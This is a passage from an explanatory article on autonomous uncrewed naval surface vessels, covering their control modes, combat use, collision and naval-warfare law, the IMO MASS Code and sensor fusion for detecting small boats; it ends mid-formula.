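# Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vessels in Naval Warfare: Safety and Ethics in Crowded Coastal Waters

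## Uncrewed boats in war and the waters they share

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV), also called an unmanned surface vessel or sea drone, is a boat or ship that sails with nobody aboard. Navies use USVs to watch stretches of sea, to carry sensors and weapons alongside crewed warships, and to ram targets with explosives. Much of this happens in littoral waters, the sea near a coast, where navies share limited room with merchant ships, ferries, fishing boats and pleasure craft. Whether navies can operate USVs there safely and acceptably depends on how the boats behave around other vessels and how much of that behavior a person controls.

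Cost is part of the appeal of uncrewed vessels. They need no living quarters, and they can take on long or dangerous missions that would exhaust or endanger sailors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). Navies are also more willing to lose them. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, two US Navy officials, Gassler and Trinque (2026), told a Senate subcommittee that medium USVs could take on more risk than a crewed frigate. They meant risk to the vessel and its mission. Removing the crew does not reduce the danger to passengers on a ferry that collides with a USV.

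### Kinds of naval USV

The smallest uncrewed boats are patrol and surveillance craft a few metres long. In March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that it had sent uncrewed speedboats on patrol in its war with Iran, according to The Annapurna Express' *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, which cites Reuters. NewsX identified them as the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, a boat about five metres long that can run by itself or under remote control. The Corsair, a somewhat larger boat from the Texas company Saronic, is 24 feet (7.3 metres) long, reaches 35 knots (65 km/h) and carries half a ton for about 1,000 nautical miles, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026).

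A one-way attack USV carries explosives and explodes on impact. Its hull may be identical to a patrol boat's. In June 2026 a Corsair picked up the crew of a downed US helicopter in the Gulf of Oman, and in July three Corsairs hit an Iranian naval base. The Corsair's half-ton load can be cameras or a warhead, and a fisherman who sees the boat coming cannot tell which. Inside Unmanned Systems estimates that each boat used in July cost $1 million to $1.2 million, less than a cruise missile.

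Medium USVs are ship-sized. The US Navy's Seahawk, a three-hulled prototype from the defence company Leidos, is 135 feet (41 metres) long, according to Defense Advancement's *U.S. Navy Takes Delivery of Seahawk Unmanned Vessel*. It displaces 145 long tons with full tanks. Sea Hunter, an older vessel of much the same design, can make 27 knots. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) describes Seahawk as unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, with a payload of surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines.

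The US Navy plans for later ships to carry any payload that fits in a standard shipping container, including weapons. In a 2025 solicitation, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, it asked for vessels that could carry two forty-foot containers of 36.3 tonnes each and travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with 25 tonnes on deck. The Navy has since cancelled that competition and started another. Ceder reported in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) that the Navy ordered 30 medium USVs from three firms in September 2026, at an average of $40 million each, with the first due before the end of fiscal year 2027.

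### Who steers: one voyage

Any of these vessels can switch between three modes of control in a single day. In a hypothetical but ordinary patrol, a small USV leaves a naval harbour at dawn under **remote operation**, which means that a person elsewhere steers it over a data link. The operator sits in a remote operations centre, where people supervise or steer vessels they are not aboard. She has camera pictures, a radar display and a throttle. When a ferry backs out of its berth, she sees it on the screen and slows the USV.

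Once the boat is past the breakwater, the operator enters a line of waypoints and hands the steering to software. Under this arrangement, called **supervised autonomy**, software steers while a person watches and can step in. The boat changes course to avoid a coastal cargo ship and returns to its track without a command from her. The 2025 solicitation asked for control of several USVs at once from a single station, so she may only glance at a boat when an alarm sounds.

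The link fails twenty miles out. Nobody at the centre chose this, but the boat is now in **full autonomy**, in which software steers or selects actions and no person can intervene at the time. The boat then follows its fallback behaviour, which is what its programmers have set it to do when the link, sensors or software fail. It might stop, turn for home or carry on. The solicitation called for a vessel that could safely continue its mission. A navy may also cut the link on purpose, because radio transmissions can give away a vessel's position, and the same solicitation called for collision avoidance during radio silence.

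After forty minutes, a backup satellite channel connects. The operator finds the boat close to a drifting skiff, takes back control and steers around it.

The word "autonomous" in a product name describes what the equipment can do, not which mode was in use on a given day. A safe record under remote operation is no evidence of how the software performs alone. A person and software can also divide steering and attacking between them. Software may navigate for hundreds of miles while a person chooses the target, or a person may steer until the last few hundred metres and leave the final run to software.

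### Why littoral waters are hard

The Dover Strait, between England and France, is about 18 nautical miles wide at its narrowest. The British coastguard's usual figure for traffic there is more than 400 commercial ships a day, or one every three or four minutes, not counting yachts and fishing boats. Ships passing through keep to one-way lanes, and ferries between Dover and Calais cross those lanes.

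War makes such traffic less regular. US forces blockaded Iranian ports from 13 April to 18 June 2026. *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time* (Altman, 2026) reports that during the blockade they turned back more than 140 ships, disabled nine and let more than 50 aid carriers through. A ship that has just been ordered to turn round is hard for either a watch officer or a program to predict.

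Big ships are easy to find because they broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS). International rules require AIS on larger vessels and passenger ships, but many fishing boats and dinghies have none. Radar only partly makes up for this, because wood and fibreglass reflect it weakly and waves send back echoes too (sea clutter). A filter that removes the clutter can also remove a small boat. Anchored ships swing with the tide and hide whatever is behind them. A fishing net, marked only by floats, may trail a long way from its boat and can foul a propeller. Close to shore, the water may be too shallow for the safest turn.

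At 35 knots, a Corsair covers 18 metres a second. If its sensors first detect a stationary skiff 500 metres ahead, it has 28 seconds to classify the object, choose a manoeuvre and complete it. At 10 knots, it would have about 97 seconds. At either speed, it has less time if the skiff is moving towards it, or if a person has to decide and the data link adds a delay.

Weather is a particular problem for small hulls. Trials have shown that the Corsair can operate in sea state 5 (waves of 2.5 to 4 metres), but spotting a swimmer in such a sea is harder than staying afloat and under way. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said in December 2026 that the Navy was finding that sea state "has a lot of detrimental effects" and that the boats must be the right size (Altman, *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*, 2026).

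### How USVs came into combat

On 15 August 1944, during the Allied landings in southern France, the US Navy used radio-controlled landing craft packed with four tons of TNT to clear obstacles off the beaches. It had 54 of these "Apex" boats and 27 control vessels, and had practised for two days. Some boats blasted paths as planned, but one caused heavy casualties on an American submarine chaser. Off another beach, most of the boats malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that veered towards friendly shipping. Inside Unmanned Systems, which recounts the episode, attributes the Navy's long loss of interest in such boats partly to these failures.

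In January 2017, the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, hit a Saudi frigate in the Red Sea with an explosive USV. The US admiral commanding in the region at the time judged that the boat was remote-controlled. The Houthis later attacked merchant ships with such boats and sank some of those ships. Little is publicly known about how they steered each boat.

In October 2022, Ukraine used several armed USVs and aerial drones together to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. The Conversation called the boats "self-driving", which probably overstates their autonomy, because Ukrainian operators are known to have steered their boats by video over satellite links for at least part of the way. The campaign that followed drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. In November 2026, Ukraine extended the campaign to the Mediterranean, attacking Russian ships in and near the Libyan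 port of Benghazi.

In March 2026, The Week's *Iranian Kamikaze drone boat makes first kill* (2026) attributed a USV attack on a merchant ship off Oman to Iran. The same month, the Pentagon confirmed its own patrols by uncrewed boats that can run remotely or autonomously.

On 12 July 2026, three Corsairs struck the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas. *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), a release from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, called this the first American use of sea drones in combat, which is true only if their use in 1944 is excluded. The command did not say whether anyone was steering the boats. Its video includes pictures from one boat's camera on the final approach, as D'Urso noted in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (2026). Since the boat blew up, those pictures almost certainly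 travelled over a data link, so an operator could perhaps have sent commands back, but this does not show that one did. The Corsair can reportedly also navigate without communications or satellite positioning, and coordinate attacks with other boats, but nobody has confirmed that it used either ability that night.

On 12 September 2026, Ukraine's navy announced that one of its USVs had used a heavy machine gun to sink a Russian one. *The first USV duel* (2026) describes this as the first fight between two such vessels. Russia was by then fielding its own USVs, and the one it lost was of a type known as Orcan. The Ukrainian gun was on a remote weapon station, a mount that a person can aim and fire from elsewhere. This suggests a human gunner, but it does not show who or what was steering either boat.

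In October 2026, acting US Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced that the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts had deployed with a medium USV, the first time a carrier group had done so. Vincent reported in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (2026) that the Navy would not name the vessel, but Leidos had said in September that Seahawk was sailing with the group. Medium USVs had crossed the Pacific before, when four uncrewed US ships spent five months in the region, according to Uncrowned Armory.

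Most public information about Seahawk's autonomy comes from its maker, Leidos. The company says that the ship can avoid collisions in line with the international rules, steer around restricted areas and switch to another channel if its main link fails, and that it has followed waypoints without GPS, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). Neither Leidos nor the Navy has published how much of the deployment the ship spends under human control.

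The United States was late to adopt uncrewed vessels for a country with such a large navy. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the Navy had worked on such systems for several decades but had limited success turning them into procurement programmes, and blamed leadership turnover and shifting priorities. The order for 30 medium ships followed three months later, so there will soon be far more experience with uncrewed vessels in crowded water.

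### The two bodies of rules

The first is the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. They require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing and to go at a safe speed. They also assign roles when two vessels meet. If two powered vessels are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. The other is the stand-on vessel and must at first hold its course and speed, so that its movements stay predictable. The roles also depend on the type of vessel. A powered boat normally gives way to one that is fishing with nets, so a USV has to recognise what kind of vessel it has met as well as where that vessel is. In its 2025 solicitation, the US Navy asked for software that sorts other vessels into the COLREGs categories by itself. The drafters of the 1972 rules assumed that somebody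 would be aboard. The legal definition of a warship also mentions a crew, and lawyers still disagree about whether a USV can meet it.

The second body of rules is the law of naval warfare, which applies in armed conflict and comes from treaties and the settled practice of states. Three of its duties matter most for USVs. Distinction means attacking only military objectives, never civilians or civilian ships. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. Rules of engagement, by contrast, are a state's orders to its own forces on when, where and against whom they may use force, and they are often stricter than the law.

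Suppose an enemy patrol boat is moored beside a ferry terminal. Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may target the patrol boat but not the ferry. Under proportionality, the attacker must weigh the number of passengers the explosion would probably kill against the military value of sinking the patrol boat. Precautions might mean attacking at three in the morning, when the terminal is empty, and calling off the attack if a late ferry comes in. An operator with a working link to the uncrewed boat can call it off. Without a link, the attack stops only if the software detects the ferry and someone has programmed the uncrewed boat to turn away.

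## Which rules bind an uncrewed naval vessel

A naval boat with nobody aboard could be a vessel, a warship, a weapon, a piece of government equipment, or several of these at once. The collision regulations apply to vessels. Ships have rights of passage through another country's coastal waters, and the right to stop and capture merchant ships in wartime has traditionally belonged to warships. A Corsair loaded with explosives may have to give way to a ferry like any other motorboat, and may count as a munition an hour later.

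Much of the law comes from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which sets out what states may do in each part of the sea. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but the US government treats many of its provisions as customary law (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Customary law is settled practice that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. UNCLOS uses the words "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither.

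### Is it a vessel?

Rule 3 of the COLREGs defines a vessel as any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". The definition does not require a crew. A small surveillance boat carries no passengers or ordinary cargo, but it probably still counts as a means of transportation because it carries cameras, a radar or half a ton of explosives from one place to another. In 2013 the US Supreme Court applied very similar wording in an American statute to a floating home and held that it was not a vessel, because a reasonable observer would not think it was designed to carry people or things over water. A Corsair would easily pass that test, though a drifting sensor buoy might fail it.

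National practice is consistent with this. Fletcher and colleagues compared Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that all five treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some circumstances. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian federal court decided that a craft can be a vessel without a crew physically on board. The United Kingdom registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021 alone. New Zealand will also register them, but owners have to apply for exemptions from the crewing and watchkeeping rules that their craft cannot meet. But these five countries are close allies with related legal systems, and Fletcher and colleagues conclude that states do not yet agree enough to establish a rule of customary law.

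Treating a USV as a vessel also makes practical sense, because the officer on a ferry often cannot tell whether an approaching boat has anyone aboard, and the steering rules work only if both vessels follow them. The COLREGs bind warships as well as merchant ships, so classifying a USV as a warship does not exempt it. Rule 2 holds the owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting the rules. When there is no crew, the responsibility falls on the navy, as owner, and on whoever counts as the master.

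### Is it a warship?

Article 29 of UNCLOS sets four conditions for a warship. It must belong to a state's armed forces and carry external marks showing its nationality. A commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list must command it, and its crew must be under regular armed forces discipline. A navy can meet the first two conditions by acquiring and marking an uncrewed vessel, but whether such a vessel can meet the conditions on command and crew is disputed.

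The US Navy takes the broad view in its doctrine. According to Fletcher and colleagues, the 2022 edition of the Navy's legal manual, the *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, says uncrewed systems can operate independently as ships and make any lawful use of the seas, including surface warfare. The handbook also allows the Navy to designate an uncrewed craft as a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it remotely. Article 29 does not contain the words "on board", and the argument for allowing remote command is that states wrote the conditions to make sure an identifiable officer answered for each armed ship, which an officer in a remote operations centre can do just as well.

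But its wording refers to a ship "manned by a crew", and in 1982 nobody would have read that as people ashore. Coito (2021), a US Coast Guard officer, discusses the parallel problem of the ship's master in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. International rules define the master as the person who has command of a ship, and Coito points out that being aboard has until now been the essence of command at sea. Coito cites the legal scholar Craig Allen, who asked whether the master of an uncrewed craft is the operator ashore or, when the craft is fully autonomous, its programmer. Coito found no definitive answer in the scholarship.

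The programmer is a poor candidate for a warship's commander, because he may be a civilian who left the company years ago and does not decide where the boat goes today. Someone who steers the boat remotely or supervises its autonomous operation is a much better candidate, provided that she is in the navy. If the manufacturer's technicians are steering, the boat has no crew under military discipline anywhere.

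Full autonomy complicates the broad view. If a boat counts as crewed only because people control it remotely, it might stop being a warship when it loses its data link and become one again forty minutes later when the backup channel connects. No navy could work with a status that changed this way. It makes more sense to tie status to a standing assignment, so that a named officer remains in command of the boat, and responsible for its orders and fallback behaviour, while it is out of contact. A crewed ship likewise keeps its status while its captain sleeps, but the captain can be woken. The longer a boat is designed to run with nobody able to reach it, the weaker the claim that an officer commands it.

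### May it fight, or is it only a weapon?

Warship status matters in wartime because it traditionally carries belligerent rights, which are the powers to stop and search merchant ships, capture them, enforce a blockade and attack enemy vessels. In 1856 the major European powers agreed to abolish privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to fight. A 1907 treaty then required any merchant ship converted for war to have a commissioned commander, a disciplined crew and visible marks, much as Article 29 does now. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which an international group of lawyers published through the US Naval War College in 2023, follows the traditional rule that these rights belong to warships.

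A strict reading of both rules, under which a boat that is not a warship could not lawfully sink anything, is hard to reconcile with practice. Nobody disputes that a state's armed forces may attack an enemy frigate from a missile battery on a cliff, which is not a warship either. If a one-way attack USV is a weapon, like a torpedo or a missile, then the right to attack with it depends on the status of the forces that launch it, and those sailors or soldiers are combatants whatever the boat's legal label. This is the easiest way to account for Ukraine's attacks on the Russian fleet, which were launched from shore.

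The weapon label suits a boat that is destroyed on impact, and some states already describe such boats that way. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a resolution on Iran's attacks around the Strait of Hormuz. The resolution, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), lists drone boats alongside missiles, projectiles and sea mines as threats to merchant ships. It is a political statement by a safety committee and weak evidence of what the law is.

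The label fits a boat that can return to base much less well. The Ukrainian USV that sank a Russian one with a machine gun in September 2026 was a weapon platform. A patrol boat that stops a freighter and orders it into port cannot be a kind of torpedo either. A navy has to argue that such a boat is a warship itself or an extension of a crewed warship nearby, like a boarding party's dinghy. The second argument does not work for a boat controlled from an office on land. And because a navy can swap a Corsair's load in port, any classification that depends on the load can change without other states being able to see it.

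A loaded boat that has lost its link and is drifting starts to resemble a sea mine, for which there are separate rules.

### Passing through other states' waters

A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which reaches up to 12 nautical miles from shore, but foreign ships have a right of **innocent passage** through it as long as they keep moving and do nothing that harms the state's peace, good order or security. In straits used for international navigation, ships have a stronger right, **transit passage**, which the states along the strait may not suspend. Both rights belong to all ships, so a USV must be a ship to claim them but need not be a warship, and a weapon travelling on its own has no right of passage.

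Fletcher and colleagues report that, under US policy, properly flagged uncrewed systems have the right of innocent passage. They add that vessels with sovereign immunity need not follow designated sea lanes and traffic separation schemes, but may do so voluntarily where their mission and safety allow. A careful navy would seldom want to use this exemption in a place like the Dover Strait.

An uncrewed vessel's claim to innocent passage is most open to challenge because of its sensors. Under Article 19 of UNCLOS, passage is not innocent if the ship collects information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence or security. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, warns that even an autonomous cargo ship might gather such information unintentionally, or interfere with the coastal state's communications. The objection is much stronger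 against a naval patrol USV, because the cameras and radar it needs to avoid collisions also send images of the shoreline to a naval operations centre. A coastal state can hardly require a lookout and also forbid the equipment that provides it, but it could reasonably object to what the navy stores and analyses afterwards.

The main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that one unnamed state reiterated, at the May 2026 session, its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. UNCLOS leaves a coastal state limited room to turn away every uncrewed ship. The state may not impose requirements that in practice deny innocent passage, and it may not apply its own manning rules to foreign ships in passage unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. No such standard currently requires a naval vessel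 to have people aboard. A state that wants to keep USVs out would therefore do better to argue that they are not ships.

How a USV is classified could limit a navy's access to the Strait of Hormuz. The strait is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, so the territorial seas of Iran and Oman meet in the middle. Iran requires foreign warships to get permission before entering its territorial sea, and when it signed UNCLOS it declared that only parties to the treaty could claim transit passage. The United States rejects both positions. If Iran's view were right, an American USV classified as a warship would need permission to enter Iran's territorial sea, and one that did not count as a ship would have no right to be there.

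### The sea drones Iran seized in 2022

On the night of 29 August 2022, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard began towing a US Navy sea drone in the Persian Gulf. The drone was a Saildrone Explorer, an unarmed, seven-metre sailing craft that carries cameras, radar and other sensors. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the drone after about four hours. On 1 September an Iranian frigate lifted two more Explorers out of the southern Red Sea. Two US destroyers approached, and the Iranians put the drones back in the water the next morning, with their cameras missing, according to US officials.

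An Explorer sails autonomously while a person supervises it over a satellite link. It has no engine to escape with, so neither the software nor the supervisor could do much in this case. Crewed warships got the drones back.

The US Navy called the drone in the Gulf US government property. Iranian state television said the frigate had picked up the two in the Red Sea to prevent an accident in a shipping lane, and released them once the lane was safe. The Navy said these two had been in the area for more than 200 days without incident and were at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane. China gave a similar reason in December 2016, when its navy took an American underwater glider off the Philippines. It called the glider an unidentified device that might endanger shipping, and returned it five days later.

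Under sovereign immunity, one state may not exercise its authority over another state's public vessels. This covers warships and other ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for government, non-commercial purposes. According to Fletcher and colleagues, US Navy policy relies on this wider category for uncrewed craft. The Explorers therefore did not have to meet the conditions of Article 29 to be immune. Even if they were only equipment, they were identifiable property of another state operating in international waters, and Iran had no general right to take them.

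Iran's best argument was that the craft were a hazard, perhaps even derelict, though this poorly describes craft that were still following their programmed route. A genuine emergency might justify moving a drifting, unlit vessel out of a ferry's path, but not keeping its cameras. The American case also has a weakness, because Saildrone, the manufacturer, commonly keeps ownership of its craft and sells the data they collect. If a company both owns and operates the boat, its immunity is doubtful unless the navy can show that the state is really the operator.

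No court ruled on the seizures, and Iran never claimed a right to keep the drones. The episode is good evidence that the United States will treat uncrewed craft as immune, but much weaker evidence that other states agree.

All this applies in peacetime. In war, a state may capture the enemy's military equipment and keep it. If Iran had towed away an American patrol boat during the fighting in 2026, the United States could not have complained of a breach of immunity.

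### The MASS Code

Civilian regulators have been more specific than navies about what "command" means on an uncrewed ship. In May 2026 the IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July. It covers remote operation and autonomous functions, including on ships that still carry some crew.

The Code applies to cargo ships under Chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which in practice means those of 500 gross tonnage and over on international voyages. In SOLAS, a "cargo ship" is almost any ship that does not carry passengers, so the term can include a survey vessel. The adopting resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller craft as far as practicable. The Code does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other ships that a government owns or operates solely for non-commercial service.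 It therefore does not cover a navy's own USV, whether or not that vessel is a warship, but it may cover a contractor's.

It takes a goal-based approach, which means it sets a goal, lists the functions a ship needs to achieve it, and describes the performance that would satisfy each function, rather than prescribing a particular radar or number of cameras. One goal is safe navigation. A function under that goal is the ability to take action under the COLREGs to prevent collisions, and the expected performance includes changing course or speed in good time and without creating another intolerable risk.

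To get approval, an owner describes how the ship will operate and under what conditions, such as weather, traffic density and radio coverage. These limits form the ship's operational envelope. The owner then assesses the risks, tests the systems and seeks certificates for the ship and for each remote operations centre. Throughout, the ship is held to the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. If it leaves its envelope, it must enter a fallback state that the owner has already defined and tested. A centre approved to control one ship is not automatically approved to control two, because adding another may require a review of the original assumptions.

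A human master remains responsible at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The master may be in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. The master must be able to intervene. Wherever someone can control navigation, there should be an override that is simple, takes effect immediately and works independently of the system it overrides.

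Friedman, working from a late draft of the Code, saw a contradiction between its definition of autonomous equipment as able to determine its actions without human intervention and its requirement for human oversight and control. She therefore doubted that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The adopted text keeps both provisions. They are compatible if "autonomous" refers to what the equipment can do and oversight to how people must use it, but the Code then allows little full autonomy except as a fallback. A navy could not easily comply if it wanted its USV to cross a shipping lane in radio silence.

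The Code is voluntary for now, although governments may choose to enforce it through national law. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for a binding version, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Before that, states are to collect evidence from ships in service during an "experience-building phase". Some delegations warned in May that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules, and IMO's road map allows for a change to the starting date.

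The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so as of early December it has not yet decided how that phase will work.

By adopting the Code, IMO's members accepted that a person ashore can be in charge of a ship at sea. This makes it harder to argue that a commander must be aboard, although the Code does not amend Article 29 and a master is not a naval commander. A navy could also follow the Code voluntarily in peacetime, which would give it a recognised standard to show a worried port authority.

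### Which rules apply

The table assumes the navy owns the patrol and attack boats, and a company owns and operates the chartered one. In war, the COLREGs still matter for encounters with neutral and civilian ships.

| Craft | In peace | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol USV | COLREGs apply. It has passage rights if it is a ship, and immunity from seizure as a state craft. The MASS Code does not apply. | COLREGs and the law of naval warfare apply. The enemy may attack or capture it. Its right to capture merchant ships depends on disputed warship status. |
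| One-way attack USV | COLREGs apply while it operates as a vessel. Passage rights are doubtful if it is a weapon. It is immune as state property. The MASS Code does not apply. | Distinction, proportionality and precautions govern its use. The armed forces that launch it need the right to fight. The enemy may destroy or capture it. |
| Chartered civilian USV | COLREGs and civilian passage rights apply. Immunity is doubtful unless the state operates it. The MASS Code is voluntary and covers larger cargo ships on international voyages. | COLREGs apply. It may not attack or capture ships. The enemy may capture it, and may attack it if its work makes it a military objective. |

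## Seeing other traffic and being seen by it

A ferry and a USV can keep clear of each other only if at least one of them detects the other in time. Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means suited to the conditions, to judge the risk of collision. On a crewed ship, sailors do this with binoculars and radar. On a USV, sensors collect the information, and a person, software or both interpret it, depending on the mode of control.

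### Can a camera keep a lookout?

According to MySailing's *COLREGS*, most people in the field believe that a vessel with no watchkeeper cannot comply with the rules, because they have always taken "sight and hearing" to mean human senses. The U.S. Naval Institute, an association of American naval professionals, has published a detailed case for this view. Its author concedes that Rule 5 does not plainly require a person on board, but argues that courts and seamanship manuals have settled the matter. In 1872 the US Supreme Court called the lookout's duty one of the "highest importance". An English judge ruling on a 2007 collision held that safe navigation needs a good visual lookout as well as electronic aids. One standard manual accepts cameras and microphones only as supplements to a human lookout.

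These court cases all concerned crewed ships, and no judge had to decide whether a live camera picture counts as sight. They are good authority that radar alone is not enough, but for little else. The author also argues that a lookout ashore cannot watch "at all times" because satellite links drop out. This is a serious objection to remote operation, but a weaker one to a boat whose own software keeps analysing the pictures after the link fails. That software must then satisfy Rule 5 unaided.

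However, Rule 5 places the duty on "every vessel" and does not mention sailors. Norris (2018), in *Eyes and ears*, argues that giving priority to sight and hearing is still good practice when navigation is fully autonomous, and he includes what sensors can "see" and "hear". The IMO has partly accepted this view for cargo ships, since the MASS Code allows remote operators to keep a watch without being on board. A US advisory council once suggested instead adding the word "manned" to Rule 5, which would have made uncrewed craft lawful by exempting them from the duty, but would not have made them safer.

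A lookout is meant to find out what is there in time to act, so the fairest test of a USV is whether it detects what a competent sailor would, and as early. Sight also matters legally, because the rules that assign give-way and stand-on roles apply only between vessels "in sight" of one another. In fog a different rule applies, under which no vessel is the stand-on vessel. According to MarineLink, US courts have held that vessels are in sight only when seen by the human eye. If so, a fully autonomous boat is never in sight of anything, and a ferry captain who meets it on a clear day cannot rely on the crossing rule. But if a thermal camera counts as an eye, the boat might apply the crossing rule through mist while the captain, who sees nothing, follows the rule for fog. A safer test would be whether a person at the boat's position could see the other vessel.

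Autonomous vessels fulfil the duty to listen less well than the duty to watch. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or radio calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), and the Code sets no specific standard for either. It does require compliance with the COLREGs, so the owner of a ship that cannot hear would have to explain how it complies. The Naval Institute article proposes new rules requiring every USV to carry an all-round infrared camera and a microphone that picks up the frequencies of ships' horns.

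### What each sensor detects

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compare the main shipboard sensors. The table's entries for electronic sensors come from their survey. The third column applies their resolution figures to a six-metre wooden skiff lying side-on one kilometre away.

| Sensor | Range | The skiff at 1 km | What defeats the sensor |
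|---|---|---|---|
| X-band radar | Long | One faint echo, which may merge with anything 9 to 17 m to the side | Waves, rain, snow |
| S-band radar | Long | One fainter echo, which may merge with anything 17 to 40 m to the side | Small targets, waves |
| Daylight camera (4K, 60° view) | Medium | About 20 pixels wide | Darkness, glare, rain, haze |
| Thermal camera (640 pixels, 60° view) | Medium | 3 or 4 pixels wide | Warm backgrounds, heavy rain |
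| Lidar | Short to medium | Usually nothing | Rain, haze, strong light, reflections off water |
| AIS | Long | Nothing, unless the skiff has a transmitter | Silent ships, false messages, radio interference |
| Microphone | Up to about 2 nautical miles for a large ship's horn | Nothing, unless the skiff makes a noise | Wind, engine noise |

Radar times the echoes of radio pulses, so it measures distance well and works in the dark. X-band sets use a shorter wavelength than S-band sets, so they separate small objects better but perform worse in rain. S-band antennas are usually too wide for a small boat. Even a crewed warship can miss a small boat. In 2022, a US Coast Guard cutter hit an open motorboat off Puerto Rico in a fatal collision. The National Transportation Safety Board found inadequate lookouts on both vessels and difficulty in detecting small vessels by radar (*Collision between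 US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata*, 2023).

Daylight cameras are best at showing what an object is. An image of a skiff twenty pixels long may be enough to tell it from a buoy, but not to show whether it has nets out, and the image shrinks to six or seven pixels if the skiff turns end-on. Thermal cameras detect heat and work at night, when an outboard motor or a person stands out against cold water. In the Gulf in August, the sea can be almost as warm as human skin, and much of that contrast disappears.

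Lidar uses laser pulses to measure distance to within about two centimetres. This is ideal for docking, but lidar's short range is a problem at high speed. A boat travelling at 35 knots will reach an obstacle first detected 200 metres ahead in 11 seconds. Some boats also carry the millimetre-wave radar used in cars, which measures an object's speed directly and works in most weather, but also has a short range.

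AIS positions are usually accurate to within about ten metres. Large ships under way transmit every few seconds, but many small craft transmit only every 30 seconds, and a boat at 20 knots travels about 300 metres in that time. A horn signal gives only a rough direction, but it may be the earliest warning in fog, or the only sign that another captain doubts what the USV is doing.

### Putting the measurements together

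Sensor fusion combines these measurements into a single picture of the traffic. Suppose a USV is approaching a small cargo ship, and a wooden skiff is drifting just in front of the ship. The software first converts every measurement to the same time and map coordinates. If the ship is doing 20 knots, the position in a ten-second-old AIS report is about 100 metres behind the ship, so the software has to move that position forward before comparing it with a fresh radar echo.

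The vision system must also correct for the boat's rolling and pitching. With a single camera, it estimates distance from how far below the horizon an object appears. If the camera is three metres above the water, an error of a tenth of a degree can make a skiff 500 metres away seem as near as 390 metres or as far as 700.

Next, the software picks out likely objects in each sensor's data and groups the measurements that seem to come from the same object. It predicts where each known object should be now, draws a zone around that point and matches any measurements inside the zone to that object. The cargo ship's AIS report, strong echo and picture match easily. The skiff's faint echo may also fall inside the ship's zone, and a poorly designed program will then treat the skiff as part of the ship. An anchorage with dozens of boats creates many more chances for this mistake.

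The software then keeps a track for each object. A track is a running estimate of the object's position, course and speed, and of how uncertain each value is. The software relies on the radar for distance and on the camera for bearing and type. If a wave hides the skiff, a good program keeps its track for several seconds before deleting it. The tracks go to the operator's screen or to the software that calculates the risk of collision.

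Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a radar and a camera each detected a skiff 70% of the time, and their failures were independent, at least one would detect it 91% of the time. In practice, the failures are partly linked, because the trough of a wave can hide a low hull from both at once. Software that accepts a detection from either sensor also accepts the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the detection rate would fall to 49%, again assuming independent failures.

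Those rates are hypothetical, and measured ones for naval USVs are hard to come by. Liu and colleagues, reviewing the field in late 2026, still count standard tests for restricted visibility and the detection of small objects among its open problems. Because real pictures of boats in fog are scarce, researchers often add fog to clear ones. One common formula for the brightness of each pixel is

g = f × t + A × (1 − t)

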